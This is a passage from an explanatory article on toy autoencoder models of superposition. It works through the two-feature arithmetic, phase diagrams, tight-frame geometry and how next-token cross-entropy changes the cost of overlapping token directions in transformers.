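# How far toy autoencoder models explain transformers trained on next-token prediction

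## What is a toy autoencoder, and how does its training differ from a language model's?

A toy autoencoder is a small neural network that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one and is trained to reconstruct the original list from it. Researchers use it to explain how large language models seem to keep track of far more properties of a text than they have internal dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the now-standard account in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress artificial data whose properties they knew in advance, and found that a network could fit five properties into two dimensions.

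A language model, by contrast, is scored during pretraining, the long first stage of its training, on how well it predicts the next word of a text, not on whether it keeps any particular property intact. Some lessons from the toy may therefore fail in the language model even if others hold.

### Features, directions and superposition

A household could track its shopping with a single pin on a round board. Five arrows run out from the centre, 72 degrees apart, for milk, bread, eggs, soap and coffee, in that order round the circle. When the milk runs out, somebody moves the pin one unit along the milk arrow. If two things run out, they move it one unit in the first item's direction and then one unit in the second's.

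The pin's position is only two numbers, but the board has to record five facts. Researchers call each fact a feature, meaning a property of the input that a network represents. In the simplest picture, each feature is represented as one direction in the network's activations, which are the numbers a layer computes for a given input. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "contains a dog" as examples for text or images.

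Reading the board means measuring how far the pin has moved along each arrow. When only milk is missing, the reading is 1 on the milk arrow, 0.31 on its neighbours, bread and coffee, and −0.81 on eggs and soap, even though those four items are in stock. Each reading is the overlap between that arrow and the milk arrow, which is the inner product of two directions of length one. Interference is the false reading that one active feature causes in another. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

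The board works only because items seldom run out together. If the milk and eggs are both gone, the pin lands on the bread arrow, and someone buys bread instead. If all five items are gone, the pin is back at the centre, as if the cupboard were full. The scheme therefore needs sparsity, meaning that each feature is inactive on most inputs. The average number of features active at once is the activation density, written E. Sparsity seems a fair assumption about language. As Elhage and colleagues point out, most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King.

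In a space of m dimensions, only m directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with m. Two dimensions therefore leave little room, while a language model's hundreds or thousands of dimensions can fit many directions that overlap only slightly.

Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity. A neuron, or single coordinate of a layer, is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as neurons often do. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but so would a rotation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features on perpendicular directions. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions still don't overlap and no information is lost. The survey therefore adopts a definition from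 Prieto and colleagues that is based on directions rather than neurons. Under this definition, the directions must overlap, and a single decoder (any procedure that estimates the feature values from the compressed vector) must be able to recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the geometry. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human would understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, but acknowledged that it was slightly circular and did not commit to it.

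### The toy autoencoder

The third definition explains the design of their experiment. They imagined a large network with one neuron per feature and asked whether a smaller one could store its activations. Nobody knew the true features of a real network, so they invented the data. An input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which they call an arbitrary choice. In the basic version, the features are independent, and they usually share the same S.

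The network has a bottleneck of width m, smaller than n, and it works in two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. Multiplying the input by W combines these directions into a single hidden vector, and multiplying that vector by the transpose Wᵀ gives its dot product with each direction. The bias b adds a fixed offset for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

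On the shopping board, missing milk is the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and WᵀWx gives the readings (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Adding a bias of −0.31 to every reading lowers the milk reading to 0.69 and the two false alarms to zero. The ReLU then sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). This output identifies the missing item correctly but slightly understates the amount. Lengthening the arrows to about 1.2 units and adjusting the bias to match would correct the amount for this input. Training searches for suitable directions, lengths and biases, and the experimenter supplies only the data and the measure of error.

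That measure is the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between input and output, with a weight on each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the feature's importance, which the experimenter chooses. In one of the first experiments, with 20 features and 5 dimensions, each feature's weight was 30 per cent lower than the previous one's. When the network doesn't have room for every feature, it keeps its loss lowest by sacrificing those with small Iᵢ.

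The toy autoencoder uses the same matrix to write and read features, which makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature. The bias lets the network output an average value for a feature it doesn't represent, and a negative bias lets it discard small amounts of noise. As a baseline, Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU, which never stores more features than its m hidden dimensions.

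Later work has kept the architecture and changed the data. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, drop the importance weights and let some features occur more often than others, so a common feature matters more only because errors on it are more frequent. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, also weight all features equally, and begin with features that are equally frequent. Prieto and colleagues replace the invented data with word lists from real text. "The toy model" therefore now refers to several related models, and a result from one may not hold for the others.

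### The language model

A decoder-only transformer, the usual design for a language model, reads text from left to right as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The textbook chapter *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes its parts. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. That vector begins the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The layers are grouped into blocks, from 12 to 96 or more. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward layer, which processes each position separately. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

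The training loss is the next-token cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The same textbook's chapter on *Large Language Models* uses the phrase "So long and thanks for", which continues with "all". If the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it gives 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Training averages these losses over many positions and adjusts all the weights to lower the average, working backwards from the output through every layer to the embeddings. The text already contains the correct next tokens, so no human has to label them.

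Developers then train most language models further, to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. The comparison with the toy autoencoder covers only pretraining.

### The two side by side

The toy autoencoder resembles the first and last steps of a language model. A token's identity can be written as a list with a single 1 and tens of thousands of zeros, which is about as sparse as an input can be. The embedding matrix compresses that list into a much shorter vector, and the unembedding matrix expands a vector of the same length into one score per token. Jurafsky and Martin note that the two matrices are commonly transposes of each other, like W and Wᵀ. The toy leaves out nearly everything a language model has between these two matrices.

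| | Toy autoencoder | Language model in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The input itself, feature by feature | The token that came next |
| Who fixes a feature's importance | The experimenter, by a weight in the loss or a frequency in the data | Nobody directly; it depends on how much the feature helps prediction |
| Loss | Squared error, summed over features | Cross-entropy over the vocabulary |
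| Depth | One linear map down and its transpose back up | Typically 12 to 96 or more blocks between embedding and unembedding |
| Nonlinearity | A single ReLU at the output | Attention, feedforward and normalisation layers in every block, then a softmax |
| Are features independent? | Yes, in the basic version | No; "December" and "Christmas" tend to turn up together |
| Are the true features known? | Yes, they are the coordinates of the input | No; researchers have to estimate them |

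Liu and colleagues, who use the toy model to explain why wider language models have lower loss, acknowledge that it "differs from LLMs in architecture, data, and loss". They argue that they can leave out the transformer layers because they are studying representation rather than prediction, and that loss scales the same way with squared error as with cross-entropy. In their conference slides, they say the same about replacing the softmax with a ReLU and a bias, and they call their matching of features to tokens "naive". They are defending the toy model only as a way to study how loss scales with width, and their arguments don't cover other questions, such as which features a middle layer keeps.

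Toy models are useful because, as the last row of the table shows, researchers can read a feature's direction from the weights. The direction of feature 17, for example, is column 17 of W. A transformer has no such column. Shi and colleagues say that one first needs a hypothesis about how properties of the input relate to activations, and then an estimate of the directions. The most common tool for making that estimate is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Despite the similar name, an SAE is a tool for studying a trained model, whereas a toy autoencoder is a small stand-in for one. Researchers fit an SAE to the trained model's activations to list candidate features. The SAE's hidden layer is usually wider than its input.

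### Five kinds of claim

"The toy model explains superposition in transformers" could mean at least five different things.

The claim could be that language models represent more features than they have dimensions. Evidence for this has to include a count of those features. Shi and colleagues observe that labels for what individual neurons respond to don't establish how many features there are or the angles between them.

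The claim could also be about which features a model represents when there isn't room for all of them. Guo and colleagues find that when a network is too narrow for all its features, the more frequent ones are more likely to get a direction. Testing a similar claim in a transformer requires measuring each feature's frequency or usefulness independently, then checking whether that measure predicts which features the model represents. Evidence that superposition exists doesn't show whether it does.

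Two further kinds of claim concern the exponent a and the coefficient c when the loss falls with width m as c/m^a. Liu and colleagues predict an exponent close to 1 when all features share the space, so doubling the width roughly halves this part of the loss. Testing this prediction requires models of several widths, because an exponent can't be measured from a single model. The exponent doesn't determine the coefficient, since 3/m and 300/m have the same exponent but differ a hundredfold at every width.

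Constants also matter for the critical width, the smallest width at which a toy model represents every feature. Guo and colleagues find that for n features, of which E are active on average, the critical width grows roughly as E log(n/E), times a factor of order one that depends on how much the strengths of active features vary. With 10,000 features and 50 active on average, the formula gives about 265 before that factor. Applying the formula to a real model would require knowing n, E and the factor, which the formula doesn't determine.

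The fifth kind is sharpness, which is how abruptly a quantity changes as a control such as width or sparsity passes a threshold. Elhage and colleagues report what look like sudden switches between ignoring a feature and storing it. In the larger toy models of Guo and colleagues, the fraction of features represented rises continuously until it reaches one, and the transition is strictly sharp only in a limit where the number of active features is large and the total number of features is far larger. A few widely spaced measurements can't distinguish a jump from a steep slope, so a claim about sharpness needs many closely spaced ones, preferably at several model sizes.

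Each of the five kinds of prediction needs its own evidence. A toy model could predict the exponent correctly for the wrong reason, or correctly predict that superposition exists but wrongly predict which features take part. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of knowledge about a feature in a given network, from being able to read it off the activations to having an account that predicts the network's behaviour in new situations. The five kinds classify a toy model's predictions, so the two schemes can be used together.

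Elhage and colleagues write of their toy results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They guess that superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons are likely to carry over, and that a link to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) may too. They call the results on geometry and on the course of training "much more uncertain", and think there's a good chance that the neat geometric shapes are at least partly a quirk of the toy model. They leave open how realistic the toy models are and how one could tell. The best support they could offer in 2022 was agreement with four observations about polysemantic neurons, one of which was that such neurons become more common in the later layers of the vision network InceptionV1. All four observations concern whether and where such neurons appear, and none gives a measured exponent or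 constant.

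## What does the toy model predict, and why?

The toy autoencoder predicts that features will share dimensions if they are sparse enough, and that a model unable to represent every feature will drop the less important ones first. Both predictions appear in the smallest case, two features in one dimension, which can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose the household swaps its round board for a ruler with zero in the middle. The pin can now move only left or right, and its position must represent shortages of both milk and coffee. Each runs short independently with probability p, by an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Errors about milk have importance 1, and errors about coffee have importance r, which is at most 1. The bias stays at zero for now.

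The household could ignore coffee and move the pin right by the milk shortage x₁. In the toy model's notation, this is W = [1, 0]. The milk reading is then always exact and the coffee reading is always zero, so the squared error on coffee is the square of the coffee shortage, x₂². A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, and coffee runs short with probability p. The average cost is therefore

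r × p × 1/3 = rp/3

Alternatively, a milk shortage could move the pin right and a coffee shortage could move it left (W = [1, −1]), so that the pin sits at x₁ − x₂. The milk reading is then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the coffee reading is ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one item has run short, both readings are exact, because the ReLU turns the other item's negative reading into zero. Errors arise only when both run short, which happens with probability p². Both readings are then too low by the smaller of the two shortages. For example, if the milk shortage is 0.7 and the coffee shortage is 0.2, the pin sits at 0.5, so the milk reading is 0.5 and the coffee reading is 0, each too low by 0.2.

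The smaller of two uniform numbers exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t) and its average square is

∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

Both items incur this error, with importances 1 and r, so the average cost is

p² × (1 + r) × 1/6 = (1 + r)p²/6

Superposition is cheaper when (1 + r)p²/6 is less than rp/3, which simplifies to

p < 2r/(1 + r)

If the two items matter equally (r = 1), sharing the ruler is better than dropping coffee at every p below 1. If r = 0.5, sharing is better only when p is below about 0.67, and if r = 0.1, only when p is below about 0.18.

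The loss from dropping coffee is proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p². Halving p halves the first and quarters the second, so sharing eventually gives the lower loss as p falls, however little coffee matters. The exact threshold depends on what values the features can take. Shi and colleagues work the same case with features that are either fully on or off, so the smaller of two simultaneous shortages is always 1. For equally important features, this lowers the threshold from 1 to 1/2 but doesn't change the powers of p.

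### What the calculation takes for granted

The loss rp/3 exists only because the toy model has an explicit reconstruction target. The model is penalized for reconstructing a feature wrongly even if nothing uses that feature, just as the household is penalized for misreporting the coffee shortage even if nobody wanted coffee. The value of r is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on what else the network represents.

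The factor is p² because the two items run out independently. If they always ran out together, the factor would be p. If they never did, it would be 0, and sharing would cause no problems. A later section covers features that occur together.

The ReLU matters most. Without it, a milk shortage of 0.7 would give a coffee reading of −0.7, and the error in each item's reading would equal the other item's full shortage. The loss from sharing would then be (1 + r)p/3, which is more than rp/3 at every p. This is the two-feature version of the earlier finding that the toy without a ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions.

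### The phase diagram

To test the two-feature case, Elhage and colleagues fixed one feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the probability that a feature is active from 1 to 0.01. For each combination of values, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They then plotted whether the network ignored the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension. They call this plot a phase diagram, after the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam.

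The map has the three regions expected from the arithmetic. When the extra feature is the more important one, the roles reverse and the network drops the other feature, so an importance of 10 gives the same threshold as 0.1, about 0.18. The calculation also predicts that as p crosses the threshold, the option with the lower loss jumps from [1, 0] to [1, −1], and the graph of the lowest achievable loss has a kink. Physicists call this a first-order transition.

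The change is abrupt partly because the calculation compares only a few candidate sets of weights. The original paper includes a comment by Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher who reproduced the experiment and solved the two-feature case exactly, without a bias, over all possible weights. The best weights often resembled the idealized ones but differed from them in size. In one part of the map, they shifted gradually from one solution to another as sparsity changed, which explains a blurry patch in the trained results.

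McGrath also found a solution missing from the original list. When both features are dense and important, the best weights can be close to 1/√2 for both. Milk and coffee then push the pin the same way, and each reading is the average of the two shortages. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. With weights of exactly 1/√2, the loss is (1 + r)(p/6 − p²/8), which is lower than the loss for opposite directions when p is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

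The bias also changes the comparison, because it lets the decoder always output a dropped feature's average. Shi and colleagues point out that this gives a lower loss than outputting zero. When coffee is dropped, the loss falls from rp/3 to r(p/3 − p²/4). The table gives the value of p below which opposite directions, still with zero bias, have a lower loss than each alternative.

| Importance of coffee (r) | Drop coffee, output zero | Drop coffee, output its average | "Confused feature" |
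|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

So for equally important features, the claim that "superposition wins at every p below 1" is true only when superposition is compared with the weakest alternative. These figures are rough, because training can also adjust the lengths and biases of the opposite directions. But for rare features, superposition wins in every comparison.

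Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the phase diagrams in another comment on the paper, found that they also look quite different with other activation functions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) derives a phase diagram for a toy with a quadratic activation in place of the ReLU. Features can still be ignored, share dimensions or get dedicated ones, but the transitions between these outcomes become smoother as features become sparser. In that model, whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare large values. Shi and colleagues give the threshold as 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve. Above it, features of middling importance get a fraction of a dimension, while below it each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

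### Pairs, pentagons and other shapes

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to fit five features of decreasing importance into two dimensions, and the arrangement depended on how often the features were inactive. With dense features, the networks represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, four of them formed two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, all five fitted in as a pentagon.

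These shapes come from the inputs with a single active feature, which account for nearly all of the loss when features are very sparse. On those inputs, as on the shopping board, only positive overlaps can cause false readings, so the loss is lowest when directions point away from each other. If a fixed number of equally important features have directions of length one and the bias is zero, training amounts to spreading points over a sphere. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of finding how electrons that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere.

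They then trained larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied the sparsity. To count the features a network had stored, they added up the squared lengths of all the feature directions, since the length is near 1 for a stored feature and near 0 for an ignored one. As sparsity rose, the number of dimensions per stored feature fell unevenly, with a plateau at 1 and then a wide one at 1/2, where the features formed antipodal pairs. At 1/2, 30 dimensions hold about 60 features, so the network ignored about 340 of the 400.

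To see what happened to individual features, they defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The bottom adds up how far every feature, including i itself, projects onto its direction. A feature with a direction to itself has D = 1, and a member of an antipodal pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. On the shopping board, milk has an overlap of 0.31 with two items and −0.81 with two others. The squares, including milk's own 1, add up to 2.5, so D is 2/5. Five features share two dimensions equally.

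In the trained networks, the values of D clustered at such fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (cubes with one face twisted by 45 degrees). The networks also combined small shapes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions split into a triangle, with D = 2/3 for each feature, and a pair at right angles to it, with D = 1/2 for each. If the five had shared the space equally, each would have had D = 3/5.

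The shapes survive when some features are somewhat rarer than others. Elhage and colleagues started with a pentagon of features that were each active 5 per cent of the time. When they made one feature rarer, its neighbours moved towards it and the pentagon stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two antipodal pairs that left it out. Training often settled on the worse of the two arrangements, so they trained each network several times and kept the best result.

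### Why the fractions are so tidy

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) derives all these shapes from one condition, called capacity saturation. The dimensionalities of all the features can add up to at most m, the number of dimensions, and capacity is saturated when they add up to exactly m.

The argument uses the matrix F = WWᵀ, which combines all the feature directions and doesn't depend on their order. An eigenspace of F is a set of directions that F stretches by the same factor, λ, without turning them. Each feature's dimensionality, Dᵢ, has an upper limit, and these limits add up to m when the network uses all its dimensions. A feature reaches its limit only if its direction lies entirely within one eigenspace. So if the dimensionalities add up to m, each feature must be at its limit and therefore lie within one eigenspace.

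Different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so features in one can't interfere with features in another. This is why a triangle and a pair can coexist. Within an eigenspace, the features form a tight frame, a set of directions that covers the space evenly. If k unit vectors form a tight frame in d dimensions, then λ is k/d and each feature has a dimensionality of d/k. Each feature therefore has a dimensionality of 2/3 when three share two dimensions, 2/5 when five share two, and 3/8 when eight share three.

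The theorem doesn't always determine the shape. When there is one more feature than dimensions, the shape must be a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. But the corners of a cube are also a tight frame of eight directions in three dimensions, so saturation explains the fraction 3/8 but not why the networks learned the antiprism.

The theorem also assumes saturation. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 equally important features, widths from 16 to 512 and sparsity from 0 to 99 per cent. The dimensionalities added up to nearly m throughout, though they fell slightly short at high sparsity, where some features spread over several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues have verified saturation only in toy models.

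Random directions serve as a baseline because they involve no learning. The dimensionalities of 1,024 random directions of equal length add up to about 99 per cent of the maximum at width 16, but only about 67 per cent at width 512. A total near the maximum in a narrow network is therefore weak evidence that training arranged anything. The main support for the assumption comes from the wide networks.

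### What happens with thousands of features

Ten thousand directions in a thousand dimensions can form a single tight frame, with D = 1/10 for every feature. Large toy models whose features are all alike seem to learn something very close to such a frame.

In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained toy models with up to 8,192 features, all equally important and equally frequent. They used separate matrices for writing and reading, and studied their product, which takes the place of WᵀW. Each diagonal entry shows how strongly a feature drives its own readout, while the off-diagonal entries show how much it affects the readouts of other features.

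They found no pentagons. In a network with 512 features, each active 4.5 per cent of the time, the diagonal entries were all about 1.29 and the biases all about −0.18, while the off-diagonal entries looked like noise around zero. As the number of features grew, the rows became statistically more alike, and the total interference reaching each readout came closer to a bell curve. Each output is then approximately

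x′ᵢ = ReLU(a(xᵢ + ν) + b)

where a is the shared diagonal value, b is the shared bias and ν is random interference with standard deviation σ. These three numbers determine the loss. With a = 1.29 and b = −0.18, an inactive feature correctly reads zero unless ν exceeds 0.14. A feature of strength 0.5 reads about 0.47 when there is no interference, a small distortion like the one on the shopping board.

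Training can choose a and b freely, but σ has a lower limit:

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

The first bracket is the variance of a single feature, and the second grows with the number of features per dimension. With 10,000 features, 50 of them active on average, and 1,000 dimensions, σ is at least 0.12. The best possible matrix is a multiple of a projection, which corresponds to a tight frame. Cowsik and colleagues built one by hand from a Hadamard matrix, a grid of plus and minus ones with perpendicular rows, and optimized only a and b. Plotted in colour, it looks like an ornate carpet, which gave the paper its title, while the trained matrices look random. The handmade and trained matrices had essentially the same loss, so the fine pattern of the weights makes no difference in this regime, and studying individual entries could not show how the network works.

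This explains why the tidy shapes disappear. On the ruler, milk has one neighbour with an overlap of −1, so the interference depends entirely on that neighbour's value. In the example with 10,000 features, the root-mean-square overlap can be as small as 0.03, and each readout receives about 50 small pushes in both directions. Only their total spread affects the loss, and many arrangements have the same spread, so the loss no longer favours a particular polygon. The small shapes also hold too few features. The most crowded of those listed above, the square antiprism, holds fewer than three per dimension, and this example needs ten.

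*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the directions learned by the original toy model sometimes resemble an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount, as in the triangle. But low overlap alone is weak evidence of learning. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared random directions with the theoretical minimum for average squared interference under the best linear readout. All seven random sets came within 0.05 per cent of the minimum, so a trained network that comes equally close has done no better than chance.

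The costs from the ruler example also appear in the large solution. When features are rare and the network has very little width, the loss per feature is about p/3, the cost of dropping an item of importance 1. Once m/n is well above p, the loss per feature is roughly p²n/m, ignoring logarithmic factors, with the same p² factor as the cost of sharing. This loss is inversely proportional to width, a prediction that a later section compares with language models.

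The symmetric solution describes networks that represent every feature, unlike the 30-dimensional networks that ignored most of their features. A toy model that uses the same matrix for writing and reading represents every feature only above the critical width of Guo and colleagues, which a later section examines.

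## What changes when the loss is next-token cross-entropy?

The toy autoencoder has a target value for each output, but a language model's training text supplies only the token that came next, so overlapping directions affect the loss differently. The comparison is simplest at the output layer, where each token k has a row wₖ in the unembedding matrix and its logit is the dot product of wₖ with the final hidden vector h. The rows correspond to the toy's feature directions, and the logits to its readings.

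### How each loss corrects an error

Training follows the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each output. In the toy model, with every importance set to 1, the gradient for reading i is 2(x′ᵢ − xᵢ). When the target is 1, training pushes a reading of 0.69 up and a reading of 1.31 down by the same amount, and it doesn't push a reading of exactly 1. Once a false reading has fallen below zero, the ReLU passes no gradient back through it.

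For cross-entropy, the gradient for the logit zₖ is

∂L/∂zₖ = qₖ − yₖ

where qₖ is the probability the model gave to token k, and yₖ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. In the earlier example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". The gradient for "all" is then −0.56, and the gradients for the other tokens add up to 0.56, in proportion to their probabilities. Training raises the logit of "all" and lowers the rest. Adding 10 to every logit would change nothing, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. When "all" is the only possible continuation, its logit also has no value at which training stops. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient is still −0.01.

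Most contexts allow several continuations. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, give the example of "I like", which "dogs" or "cats" may follow. If each follows half the time, the average gradient is zero when the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the lowest possible loss and equals the entropy of the text.

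The two losses also weight small errors differently. If a model's logits are nearly perfect, an error of 0.5 in the logit of a token whose true probability is 0.4 adds about 0.03 to the loss. The same error on a token with a probability of 0.0001 adds about 0.00001. The weight on a token's logit therefore changes with the context, unlike the toy's fixed importance Iᵢ.

Cross-entropy also changes what happens when a model ignores a feature. The toy model can set a feature's direction to zero, which loses that feature without affecting how it reads the others. A token with a zero row still has a logit of zero in every context, so the softmax still gives it some probability. The gradient for a row is (qₖ − yₖ)h, so whenever a token receives some probability but doesn't come next, its row moves slightly away from h. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models end up in strong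 superposition, because the best row for an unimportant token has a nonzero length and negative overlaps with the others. Every token had a nonzero row in the four model families they examined, but this is weak evidence for their suggestion because the rows of a randomly initialized matrix are also nonzero.

### What one overlap costs

To find the cost of an overlap, Liu and colleagues consider a case in which the transformer layers have worked perfectly. The hidden vector has length 1 and points exactly along the row of the right token. If every row has length s, the right token's logit is s, and a rival whose row has an overlap of cⱼ with the right one has a logit of s·cⱼ. The loss is

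L = ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(s(cⱼ − 1)))

The table applies this formula to a single rival. For comparison, the toy column gives the squared false reading when one feature is active at strength 1, the directions have length 1 and the bias is zero. All the figures are illustrations rather than measurements of a real model.

| Overlap with the rival | Toy, squared error | Cross-entropy, s = 5 | Cross-entropy, s = 10 |
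|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.030 | 0.0009 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.000002 |

Both losses penalize positive overlaps more than negative ones, but for different reasons. In the toy model, a negative overlap does no more harm than zero overlap because the ReLU removes the negative output. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), which studies a related reconstruction model, describes this use of the ReLU as error correction. Under cross-entropy, a negative overlap is better than zero overlap because it lowers the rival's logit further. At s = 5, moving the overlap from 0 to −0.3 lowers the loss by about 0.005, while moving it from 0 to 0.3 raises the loss by about 0.023.

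Positive and negative overlaps therefore don't cancel. If half the rivals have an overlap of 0.3 and half have −0.3, the average loss is about 0.016, more than twice the loss at zero overlap. The spread of the overlaps raises the loss even if their average is zero, so squared overlaps matter here as well as in the toy model.

Longer rows reduce the loss caused by the same overlap. The correct token's logit exceeds its rival's by s(1 − c), so doubling s doubles this gap and squares the odds against the rival. With an overlap of 0.3, increasing s from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.030 to 0.0009. Lengthening directions doesn't solve the problem in the toy model, because a direction that is too long makes the correct reading overshoot its target. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues call the softmax strong at error correction and suggest that this gives superposition an advantage.

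### Tens of thousands of rivals

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose that there are V rivals and that their overlaps are random, with an average of zero and a variance of 1/m, as for random directions in m dimensions. When s·c is small, exp(sc) is about 1 + sc + s²c²/2. The middle term averages to zero and the last to s²/(2m), so the sum over rivals is about

A(1 + s²/(2m)), where A = V·exp(−s)

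Putting this into the logarithm and keeping the first term in 1/m gives

L ≈ ln(1 + A) + [A/(1 + A)] · s²/(2m)

The first part would remain even at unlimited width. The second is inversely proportional to m, like the toy model's loss when all features share the space, but its coefficient depends steeply on s. The table uses V = 50,000, again as an illustration.

| Row length s | A | Part that doesn't depend on width | Coefficient of 1/m |
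|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 35 |
| 12 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 17 |
| 15 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Increasing the row length from 12 to 15 cuts the coefficient tenfold, so at a width of 1,000 the width-dependent loss falls from about 0.017 to 0.0017. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy therefore keeps the exponent at 1 but changes the coefficient, and there is no reason to expect a coefficient fitted to a toy autoencoder to match a language model's.

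Liu and colleagues simplify further by assuming that A is much smaller than 1, which turns the coefficient into A·s²/2. This gives 22 instead of 17 at s = 12, and 113 instead of 35 at s = 10.

The expansion also requires s²/m to be small. When s = 12, s²/m is 0.14 for m = 1,000, which is small enough, but 2.25 for m = 64. In the second case, if the overlaps are normally distributed, the expansion gives only about half of the true increase in the sum over rivals.

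Close neighbours are a more serious problem. If "cat" and "cats" had an overlap of 0.6, then at s = 12 this one token would add as much to the sum as about 1,300 tokens with no overlap. A few such neighbours could add more to the sum than the random background does, and their overlaps need not shrink as width increases.

The average overlap matters for the same reason. Liu and colleagues point out that it should be slightly positive in language, because contexts such as "I like" pull the rows for "cats" and "dogs" together. At s = 12, an average overlap of 0.01 adds about 0.028 to the loss, more than the entire width-dependent part of the loss at m = 1,000. The exponent stays at 1 only if this average doesn't change as models get wider.

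Finally, s must not change with width. Liu and colleagues found that the average row length was roughly the same at all widths within each model family. But s is the row length times the length of the hidden vector, and they set the hidden vector's length to 1. A standard normalization layer outputs a vector of length √m before it applies its learned scaling factors, so constant row lengths support the assumption only if those factors offset the growth of √m with width.

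### What limits the length

Longer rows reduce the effect of interference on the loss, but Liu and colleagues argue that the uncertainty of language keeps training from lengthening them until that effect disappears. Suppose "cats" follows a context 70 per cent of the time and "dogs" 30 per cent. The two logits must then differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The hidden vector h must therefore have overlaps with the two rows that differ by 0.17 when s = 5, but by only 0.042 when s = 20. An error in the direction of h changes the logits four times as much at s = 20 as at s = 5. With very long rows, nearly every hidden vector would put almost all the probability on one token.

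Growth is also slow. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a single softmax layer to imitate another layer whose outputs were sharply peaked. The spread of the logits grew roughly as the cube root of training time, and the loss fell as the inverse of that cube root. In the aligned example above, extra length reduces the loss exponentially because the right token has a fixed lead. In this experiment the hidden vectors were random, so some always fell almost halfway between two rows. Doubling the length s halves the share of these near-ties, so the loss falls only as 1/s, and the gradient that drives further growth falls as 1/s².

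The same team then examined training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. The spread of the logits first grew at close to the predicted rate, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The team attributes the later drop in loss to changes in the directions of the vectors. Pythia's developers had used strong weight decay, which shrinks weights during training and may partly explain the levelling off.

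### Overlap without crowding

The basic toy's directions overlap only for lack of room. Next-token prediction can favour overlap even when there is plenty.

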